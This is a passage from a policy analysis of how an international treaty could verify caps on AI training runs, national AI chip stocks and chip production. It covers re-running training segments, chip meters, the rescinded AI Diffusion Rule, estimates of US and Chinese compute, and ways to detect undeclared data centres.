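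The operator could hand over a false record, so inspectors need to test the record. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so they re-run randomly chosen segments instead, starting each from one saved version of the model and checking whether they arrive close to the next. If the operator has faked a fifth of the segments, ten re-runs have an 89 per cent chance of hitting at least one fake. If only one segment in a thousand is fake, inspectors need about 2,300 re-runs for a 90 per cent chance.

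This calculation assumes that re-running a fake always exposes it. But results differ slightly even between honest runs, so inspectors have to accept small deviations. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might construct records that pass without having done the work. Further tests could make such records harder to construct, but nobody has a complete solution.

Re-running also involves the operator's code, data and model parameters, which are its most valuable secrets. Inspectors would do the re-running in a cluster that both sides guard. The inspecting side would supply the machines, and the operator would control what information leaves the cluster, ideally only a verdict on whether the record is correct. No such cluster exists between rival states.

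Counting operations on the chip would be more direct. The H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and the owner can reach them through the chip's built-in software. Other readings from chips have the same weakness. Kimpson reports that Rahman and Tajdari identified training with 98 per cent accuracy from such readings on nine types of chip, but detection fell to 43 per cent against the best disguise. A dishonest operator may not need a disguise, because its own software collects the readings and could replay old ones.

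A tamper-resistant meter would take up little space on a chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design with 10,000 small security blocks that would occupy less than 1 per cent of an H100. It also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another 4 years to get them into enough chips. The United States would then have to trust meters in chips made in China, and China would have to trust meters designed in the United States. Existing security hardware gives neither country much reason to do so. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security technologies from Intel and AMD, and correcting a flaw built into the hardware can mean replacing the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

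Separate devices that read the traffic between chips would avoid this problem, because both sides could inspect them and add them to existing machines. But the strongest versions need redesigned network hardware, and the operator would have to leave the traffic unencrypted or hand over the keys.

| Method | What it can prove | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, cameras | Declared chips are present and stay in place | Size and layout of the site | Usable now |
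| Power probes on chips | A chip is training or has departed from approved work | Activity patterns, and code during the reference recording | Tested on single chips; a large site may need one per chip |
| Link limits | A group cannot efficiently join a large parallel run | Almost nothing about the model | Less than 2 years, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Re-running samples | Declared work took place as described | Code, data and parameters, inside a guarded cluster | 1 to 5 years, according to Scher and Thiergart |
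| Network taps | Traffic matches the declared work | Data passing between chips | Strongest versions need new hardware |
| Tamper-resistant meters | Number of operations on each chip | Little beyond the total | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 years to spread |

The parties could also soon gather evidence from staff. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence in their six layers of verification, alongside chip security, network taps and physical sensors. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on its Gemini models, so keeping a run of that kind secret would require many people to stay silent. But a state could use a small, closely watched team, and such teams may shrink further as AI takes over more of the engineering. Even so, Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around the technical layers until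 research progresses substantially.

### Training across several sites

A treaty might exempt small data centres to reduce the number of inspections, but several small sites can train a model together. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each have as many chips as one site with 100,000. If slow connections between the sites halved their efficiency, they would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days instead of 29.

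In late 2024, the published evidence for training over slow links came from fairly small models. The largest in Scher and Thiergart's review had 7 billion parameters, less than a fiftieth of Llama's 405 billion. In one experiment, a model with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse than with ordinary training when the groups exchanged corrections every 125 steps. Developers have had two years to improve on this, so negotiators should treat these figures as the minimum of what is now possible. A government can also lay fast cables between its own sites, which removes much of the difficulty.

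The cap therefore has to apply to each model's total compute, wherever the chips are, and inspectors have to combine the accounts of all sites. Baker and colleagues already count chips spread over many locations as one cluster if one organisation controls them all. But a government could make several companies each contribute a small share of their chips to a joint run, which this definition would not cover. In that case, Shavit would treat all the companies' chips as one pool, which requires many more inspections. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors may have to monitor even sites with a few hundred chips.

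All of these checks rely on a list of known chips. Shavit's random samples come from that list, and probes and link limits can be used only where inspectors have access. Baker and colleagues observe that a rational violator will choose the route least likely to be detected. Better checks at declared sites would push a violator towards chips that are not on the list. With 10,000 undeclared H100s, it could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month without creating a discrepancy in the accounts at any declared site.

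## Limiting a country's total AI compute

Under a stock cap, inspectors add up the compute a country has installed and compare the total with its allowance. They do not need to know what the chips are doing, as they would under a cap on training runs. The parties do need a ledger of chips, and they must agree on its rules before they can interpret the totals.

### What goes into the ledger

A ledger of a country's AI chips needs a minimum chip performance, or it would have to include gaming cards and phones. Manufacturers can then design chips that fall just below the minimum. After the United States tightened its export thresholds in October 2023, Nvidia developed the H20 for Chinese customers. It has about 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed of an H200 but a high memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads data from its memory. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in the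 Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. A treaty with the same thresholds would not have counted any of them, although the H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models.

The simplest unit to limit is the chip, because inspectors can check serial numbers. But a limit on the number of chips allows more compute whenever better chips appear. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calculates that about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips have the processing performance of 50,000 H100s. A country limited to 50,000 chips could therefore almost quadruple its compute by replacing H100s with GB300s.

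A limit set in megawatts has a milder version of this problem. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. Compute per megawatt therefore rose by about a third each year. At that rate, a developer with a fixed power supply could double its compute in about two and a half years if it kept replacing its chips.

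TPP and H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, so they stay meaningful when chips improve, but they leave out memory. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, report that the H200 has about 32 per cent more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth. Suppose country A has 1 million H200s, country B has 1.4 million 910Cs, and a treaty forbids either to hold more than the other:

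| Unit | Country A | Country B | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1 million | 1.4 million | B |
| TPP | 15.8 billion | 16.8 billion | B |
| H100-equivalents | 1 million | 1.06 million | B |
| Memory bandwidth, in H200s | 1 million | 0.93 million | A |

Each country would have a reason to argue for the unit that makes its own holdings look small. A combined measure might settle the argument. Epoch AI published one for inference in November 2026 that accounts for memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, by this measure, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Inference capacity per unit of arithmetic speed therefore rose by about 77 per cent, and a cap in H100-equivalents would not reflect that increase. But to use a combined measure, the parties would have to agree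 on how much weight to give each component, and revisit those weights as chips change.

Chips should come off the ledger only with proof that they have been retired, such as destruction in front of inspectors. If a declaration were enough, a party could write off working chips and move them elsewhere. Writing chips off automatically at a certain age would be simpler, but any still running after that age would not be counted.

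The ledger's rule for compute owned or rented abroad could use a threshold from the US controls of November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they go to a data centre that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

### How much compute the two countries have

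Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running by then. The world's stock tripled during 2025. Since 2024, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total sold would pass 50 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2026.

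The newest national estimates come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which reported in October 2026 that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, those shares would be roughly 14 million in the United States and 2 million in China.

ChinaTalk built its estimate for China from the separate ways in which the country obtains compute:

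| Source of compute | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Compute rented or owned abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Without the compute abroad, the total is about 1.8 million, close to the 2 million implied by Epoch AI's share. The two figures are only partly independent, because ChinaTalk took its figures for Nvidia and Huawei chips from Epoch AI. A second ChinaTalk author made a separate estimate based on the needs of Chinese models and also got about 2.8 million.

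Some published comparisons of national compute differ because they use different units. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about 3 to 1. In April 2026, Phillips-Robins and Tan put the ratio between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. CSIS counted every chip equally, whatever its speed, while the higher ratio is weighted by chip performance. CSIS's total for China included 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, which at the H20's arithmetic speed amount to fewer than 300,000 H100-equivalents.

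Analysts also disagree about the number of chips. CSIS counted 790,000 A800s and H800s, two Nvidia models made for China, while ChinaTalk counted about 238,000. Phillips-Robins and Tan report that the Trump administration estimated Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Smuggling is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single smuggling plot. The Federal Reserve (2026) includes only verified systems in its data on Chinese clusters and treats the result as a lower bound.

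Even an official total can be ambiguous. A reader's comment under the ChinaTalk article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to operations on 16-bit numbers, or about 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit numbers, but the comment does not give the number format.

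The top of ChinaTalk's range is 2.7 times the bottom. If a treaty set a ceiling of 3 million H100-equivalents, outside estimates could not establish whether China was already above it. The parties would need declarations that inspectors can check, and a way to look for undeclared chips.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The nearest legal example of a stock cap is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025. It was an export control, not a treaty, so the countries under its quotas had not agreed to them. The United States and 18 close partners faced no national quota, and BIS would normally refuse licences for China and other countries under US arms embargoes. For almost every other country, BIS (2025) set a quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A country could receive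 up to twice as much if its government gave the United States assurances.

BIS described the quota as a permitted installed base, but planned to measure it by adding up the licences granted since the start of 2025. Chips delivered earlier did not count, and a country that scrapped chips would not get quota back. Companies with a special authorisation had their own quotas, and BIS did not count lost, damaged, broken, relocated or resold chips against those quotas. This exclusion is reasonable for a company that wants to keep its authorisation, but in a treaty between rivals it would let a party report chips as lost and keep using them.

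The country quotas did not cap a country's total compute either. Each approved company could build up to 5,064 million TPP in a single country by 2027, more than six times the country's quota. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that these chips did not count towards the quota. An exemption for small purchases also let each buyer import up to 26.9 million TPP per year, or about 1,700 H100s. Ten buyers who used it fully for three years could import about 51,000 H100s, slightly more than the whole quota.

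Large operators based in the United States or a partner country could apply for a wider authorisation, which let them place at most 25 per cent of their AI compute outside this group and at most 7 per cent in any one country outside it. US operators also had to keep at least half in the United States. These limits controlled where the chips were but not their number, because the permitted amounts grew with the operator's total compute. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. With this authorisation, it could have placed about 350,000 of them in one country outside the group. This is seven times the country's own quota, which again would not have applied.

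Some of the rule's reporting duties would suit a treaty. Approved operators had to report their chips at each facility twice a year, including any they had lost or sold, and let BIS review records on site. But BIS could also check its chip count against its licence files, because US rules cover advanced chips made abroad with American technology. A treaty with China would have to count chips that Huawei makes and sells in China, and no licence files exist for those.

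BIS never enforced the quotas. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have "stifled American innovation". In early 2026, the department withdrew an early-stage draft replacement that set different requirements for small, medium and very large installations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule effective 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule is still useful as a draft, but because it was never enforced, it provides no evidence of how countries behave under a quota.

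### Whether the national total matters

Phillips-Robins and Tan, two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, think US policy should track total compute. They write about chip sales to China, but their reasons also apply to a treaty. A country with more compute can do more research, serve more customers and have more influence over how others use AI. Large numbers of older chips matter too, because they can run military systems, analyse intelligence and control industrial robots. Phillips-Robins and Tan would keep the US advantage at about 8 or 9 to 1. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, would stop sales whenever the advantage fell below 10 to 1.

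They concede that such a policy depends on uncertain numbers. If intelligence agencies estimated the ratio once a year, as Moolenaar suggests, one mistake would cause a whole year of orders to be wrongly approved or blocked. The effects would last beyond that year because chips stay in use for years.

In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas of CSIS argues that the important question is whether China can gather enough chips for at least one laboratory to match the best in the United States, so national totals are the wrong measure. China would not need as much total compute as the United States to do this, just as a country does not need as many nuclear weapons as its rival to deter it. He thinks China could already match a US training cluster of 100,000 chips and might keep up as clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000.

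Estimates of the leading laboratories' compute give this argument some support. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or at most about 1.3 million each on average. China had roughly 1.8 million on its own territory. If its government had been able to give all of them to one laboratory, that laboratory would have had more compute than the three had on average.

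Doing so would be difficult, though, because the Chinese stock includes Huawei chips, H20s and smuggled Nvidia chips, which do not easily work together on one training run, and competing companies own them. ChinaTalk doubts that smuggled chips are very useful in large clusters, because Nvidia would not service them. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Horinger is only one site, and Harithas expects China to hide its largest clusters, but so far the public evidence does not show China matching the biggest US sites.

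Harithas expects a country's total compute to matter more over time. If a single leading model needs millions of chips by 2030, a country will need a large stock to compete. His objection is therefore strongest for a treaty signed soon, while one training run still uses a small share of a country's compute.

By the run formula, about 158,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation can complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in six months. A cap on a country's total compute would have to be below that level to prevent such a run if the country used all its chips for it. China would have to give up more than 90 per cent of the chips on its territory and the United States almost 99 per cent. No government is likely to accept such a cap. A higher cap would only make the run slow and costly, which might deter a company but perhaps not a government that considered the run vital.

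### The cost to ordinary users

Most AI chips are used outside the projects that worry supporters of a cap. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had less than a quarter of the AI compute running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI attributes slightly under half of Google's compute to its laboratory Google DeepMind, which would bring the four developers' combined share to about 40 per cent at most. The rest served other purposes, such as cloud customers' work and choosing what people see on social networks. A stock cap would limit these uses as well as frontier research.

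The economic cost of a cap depends on how far it is below what companies would otherwise install. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) found that chip production was already limiting new computing capacity, and warned that rising chip costs could price out researchers and scientists. A cap above what factories can supply would therefore cost little at first, but a strict one would soon be expensive. If governments had frozen the world's stock at the end of 2024, the world would have had only a third of the compute it actually had a year later.

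The Diffusion Rule suggests who might lose out under a cap. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, CSIS expected Malaysia to be hit hardest. Malaysia's data centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and Nvidia and the Malaysian company YTL had planned a $4.3 billion partnership there. Oracle, a US company, had planned to invest $6.5 billion, which would probably have taken Oracle over the 7 per cent limit. These were forecasts, and since BIS never enforced the rule, nobody knows how large the losses would have been.

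Under a national cap, companies would also compete for a fixed amount of compute. The leading AI developers could probably outbid many others, since OpenAI and Anthropic expanded their compute faster than the industry overall in 2025. Universities and smaller businesses might lose access first, while the laboratories whose work prompted the treaty kept most of theirs.

Governments could reserve compute for particular users or exempt some uses from the cap. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the US rule of November 2026 on remote access already exempts commercial recommendation systems. But the same chips can be used to run a recommendation system one day and train a model the next. To enforce an exemption, inspectors would have to check how the chips were being used, and a stock cap would lose its main practical advantage over a run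 cap, which is that it doesn't require such checks.

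## Finding compute that has not been declared

A stock cap spares inspectors from checking what chips do, but it depends on a complete count. If a country declares 4 million H100-equivalents and hides another million, it appears to comply with a ceiling of 4 million. The other party can check the declaration by searching the country for undeclared sites or by comparing the declared chips with records of chips made, traded and sold.

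### Searching for sites

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes large-scale AI development as detectable because it needs so much physical equipment. Epoch AI's catalogue of large AI data centres supports this for the biggest sites. Epoch's analysts start from news reports, company statements and building permits, then search satellite images for cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

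Cooling equipment also gives a rough idea of a site's size. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The catalogue's coverage of the world's AI compute rose from 26 per cent at the end of March 2026, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, to 44 per cent in September, when Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites. By 3 December the estimate was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Globaia's *The Build-out* reports that only three of the 86 sites were in China, because so few Chinese sites could be verified from open sources. The catalogue also concentrates on very large sites. Epoch AI puts the combined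 capacity of the 99 sites in one version at 20.4 gigawatts, an average of about 206 megawatts per site. Many smaller sites could together hold a significant amount of compute.

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a site can be before a search misses it. They conclude that satellites reliably find sites above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody has hidden them. Below that size, the cooling equipment looks increasingly ordinary:

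| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Similar buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger than the 2,000 square metres this site needs |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | A large share of all commercial buildings |

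Electricity records help less. Unlike most offices and shops, a data centre draws power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A site drawing 0.1 MW looks like any of millions of ordinary commercial customers. Inspectors would also need the utility's cooperation to see the records.

The 10 MW figure comes from Joshua Clymer's 2025 data centre classifier. It recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four sites are too few to establish a limit, and because the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, the real limit could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis. That analysis shows that detection is possible at 10 MW, but smaller sites may also be detectable with more effort or with methods that intelligence agencies keep secret.

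The figure may also be too optimistic. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI reports that one can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. A classifier that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would also produce a thousand false alarms in a nationwide search of a million buildings, and Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to visit suspected sites in person.

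The limit of satellite detection also depends on a site's power use, so a 10 MW site will hold more compute as chips become more efficient. Satellite detection is already far too coarse for the Scher draft, which allows at most 16 H100s outside monitored sites. A site of 10,000 H100s has about 600 times that many.

### Deliberate concealment

A state that wants to hide a data centre can generate its own electricity, so no utility has a record of the site's power use. It can also build underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They say their conclusions about concealment are very uncertain and that the subject needs more research.

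The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues more confidently that combining detection methods would make it "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep such an operation secret. The two views are compatible if the methods catch most attempts, but a treaty may need to prevent every one.

An undeclared data center can be easier to notice while it is being built than once it is running. Burying its power line would remove an obvious clue, but Scher and colleagues note that the work would take a long time and that satellites would see it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Such a cluster could get enough power and cooling, and infrared cameras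 would be unlikely to detect its heat except in shallow, calm water. But installing it would require ships that can lay power cables. Perhaps 20 to 30 of these exist, and outsiders can in principle track them by their transponders.

Repairs would be an even bigger problem underwater, because technicians cannot reach equipment in a sealed capsule. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Teague and colleagues therefore consider underground or disguised sites on land more likely.

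A state could also hide chips at a declared site. If a data centre declared at 100,000 H100-equivalents held 120,000, the difference would be well within the margin of error of Epoch AI's external estimates. Baker and colleagues suggest guarding against this by adopting a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify the design of nuclear facilities. Similar checks could reveal hidden rooms in a data centre.

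### Comparing chips with production and trade records

Records can show that chips are missing even when nobody knows where to look. For one country, the calculation is:

Missing chips = chips made + imports − exports − chips destroyed − chips counted

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because several sites can train a model together and partly because few companies make the chips. Tracking them requires proof that retired chips were destroyed and a reliable figure for production, which requires inspections at chip factories. Under the Scher draft, governments may buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody can repair them and use them elsewhere.

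Koopmanschap and Barten applied a similar calculation to the whole world, using Epoch AI's data. They could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents (which they call chips), or 78 per cent, to an owning company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese companies as a group, and 3.4 million were categorised as "other".

This remainder is much larger than the amount that is missing, because Epoch AI includes some known smaller owners, such as Tesla, under "other". Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the remainder could be traced, which would leave on the order of a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but a hidden cluster could be larger. The data record who bought the chips but not where they are, so a chip with a known owner can still be in an undeclared building. Secretly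 produced chips would not be in the data.

The records are much better for the United States than for China. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, so inspectors could account for most of the US stock from the records of these five companies. Epoch AI also notes that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new compute in China, so Chinese organisations hold many of the records inspectors would need.

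Records can expose a gap between the number of chips a company imports and the number at its sites. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the missing 50,000 chips are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, but allows that none may have reached China. C4ADS (2026), a US organisation that investigates illicit trade, found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. This does not prove that Megaspeed diverted the chips, but under a treaty a gap of this size would be a good reason for an inspection.

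Trade statistics can also be compared, because the exporting and importing countries both record a shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although customs offices can also classify the same goods differently. Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 that the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, Fortune (2025) reported.

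Individual shipments are much harder to find. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the gap in the Malaysian trade figures. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true amount.

Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025 depends heavily on an assumption about how much smuggling goes undetected. Known allegations add up to nearly 300,000. To estimate the rest, Epoch assumed that investigators and journalists detect between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling, with a median of 25 per cent. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling.

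Epoch AI also made a separate estimate from the number of Chinese resellers and the volumes they trade, which gave a median of about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the allegations. The agreement is encouraging, but both figures have wide margins of error. CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, close to Epoch AI's 169,000 for that year. However, Epoch AI took part of its method from CNAS, so these two estimates are not fully independent.

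### An error budget

If a country has 10 million H100-equivalents and inspectors miss 5 per cent, 500,000 H100-equivalents remain hidden. An error of this size is realistic, since Koopmanschap and Barten's million unaccounted-for H100-equivalents are also about 5 per cent of the world total.

Under a stock cap, the error changes the balance between the parties only slightly. If the rival has 5 million H100-equivalents, the country's true advantage is 2 to 1, not the 1.9 to 1 implied by the declared figures. The parties could allow for this by setting the cap a little lower.

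For a run cap, the same error is disastrous. At 40 per cent utilisation, 500,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than six days. The relevant question is then how much compute a country can hide before it can break the cap in some chosen period, here six months:

| Run cap | Hidden H100s needed for a run of that size in six months | Share of a 10-million stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 158,000 | 1.6% |
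| 10^26 FLOP | 16,000 | 0.16% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,600 | 0.016% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 160 | 0.0016% |

Outside estimates are far less accurate than the lower caps require. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips alone exceeds every amount in the table. The absolute error matters more than the percentage. In a country with only 2 million H100-equivalents, a 5 per cent error would leave 100,000 uncounted, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a month.

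A large violation is also more likely to be discovered than a small one. A country hiding 500,000 H100-equivalents at sites of 10,000 each would need fifty sites. If each site had an independent 10 per cent chance of discovery, the chance that all fifty would stay secret would be about 0.5 per cent. To break a run cap of 10^26 FLOP with 16,000 H100s, the country would need only two sites, and the chance that both would stay secret would be 81 per cent. Inspectors can therefore enforce a stock cap with imperfect searches, but a country may well succeed in hiding the much smaller number of chips it needs to break a low run cap.

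### What informants and intelligence could add

People can reveal a site that looks ordinary from outside. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and both have strong precedents. Their value depends on how many people know the secret. If each of 100 people at a hidden site had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 63 per cent, but with ten people it would be less than 10 per cent. Both figures may be too high for a closely watched team.

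National intelligence agencies could combine informants with intercepted communications, purchase records and better satellite images. A training run's traffic would be difficult to intercept, because it stays inside the data centre and the operator can disconnect the site from outside networks. Sensors near a suspected site can pick up vibrations from cooling equipment, even underground, but they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how small a site the agencies could find, because little is publicly known about what the agencies can do.

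### Why the opening inventory is the hardest step

Once inspectors have a complete list of chips and can track every new one, they only need to check changes to that list. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that, if the tracking works, inspectors need to search for hidden compute only when a country joins the agreement. But during that first search, they have no earlier list to compare against. Chips have passed through resellers for years, and nobody can prove what happened to many of those that broke.

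Even honest parties would find the first count difficult. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that suppliers often record a sale when they deliver chips to a server assembler, well before the chips are in use. If that delay were three months, inspectors who visited only working data centres at the end of 2025 would have missed about a fifth of the compute sold by then. They would also need to count unsold chips, which the sales data leave out.

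China would have another reason not to declare smuggled chips, since doing so could expose the people and companies that supplied them. The United States could offer an amnesty for chips that China declares at the start, but it would be accepting the results of years of smuggling. Both countries could also hide chips during the negotiations. Basing the declarations on an earlier date would help only if reliable records existed for that date.

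A mistake in the first count can remain for years, because later records track only new chips and transfers. If the first count misses 500,000 H100-equivalents and a tenth of those still working fail each year, about 295,000 will still be working after five years.

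## Limiting the annual production of AI chips

Nearly all new AI chips pass through a few factories, while the chips a country already owns may be in any of thousands of buildings. Under a production cap, inspectors count each new chip at these factories, before anyone can hide it. But companies in several countries contribute to every chip, so the parties must agree at which step to count it and which country it belongs to.

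### From lithography machine to server

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres wide. Lithography machines use light to print circuits onto the wafer in many layers. The factory then cuts the wafer into dies, or bare processors. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, comes from other factories. Packaging joins the dies and the memory into one unit, and an assembler builds several of these units into a server.

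| Step | Main makers | What inspectors could count | What a cap there would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines | Machines delivered and in use | Chips made with older machines, including Huawei's |
| Dies | TSMC (Taiwan), SMIC (China) | Wafers and working dies | Dies made before the cap |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | HBM stacks | Chips that use other memory |
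| Packaging | Mostly TSMC | Finished chips | Chips without HBM, which need simpler packaging |
| Servers | Many assemblers, such as Foxconn, Quanta and Dell | Serial numbers | Chips diverted before assembly |

A limit on lithography machines is easy to check but crude, because the same machines also print phone processors. It is also slow, since it affects only future factories. Counting wafers doesn't distinguish AI chips from phone chips either. A wafer has room for about 60 dies the size of an H100's, so a million such dies need about 17,000 wafers even if every die works. A plant that processes 50,000 wafers a month could make them in about ten days and spend the rest of the year on phone chips, so inspectors would need to know which designs the plant prints.

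Memory can limit output more tightly than dies do. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but complete only 200,000 to 300,000 AI chips. The constraint was HBM, which the United States had placed under export control in December 2024. The paper also reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. A cap on new dies starting in 2025 would not have covered this supply, but a cap on packaging would have, provided inspectors had access to the Chinese plants that turned the dies into chips.

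Advanced packaging is probably the best step at which to count AI chips. Every chip with HBM goes through it, phone processors do not need it, and Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative to TSMC's advanced packaging at a comparable scale or yield. Outsiders already try to measure production at this step and others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components describes quarterly estimates of the share of the world's advanced die, HBM and packaging capacity used by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

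### How much each company makes

Production figures are comparable only in a common unit. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025 in H100-equivalents, based on 8-bit operations. Multiplying by four gives the annual rate at that time:

| Designer | Shipped in last quarter of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Annual rate | Share of these five |
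|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 11.8 million | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 3.9 million | 21.6% |
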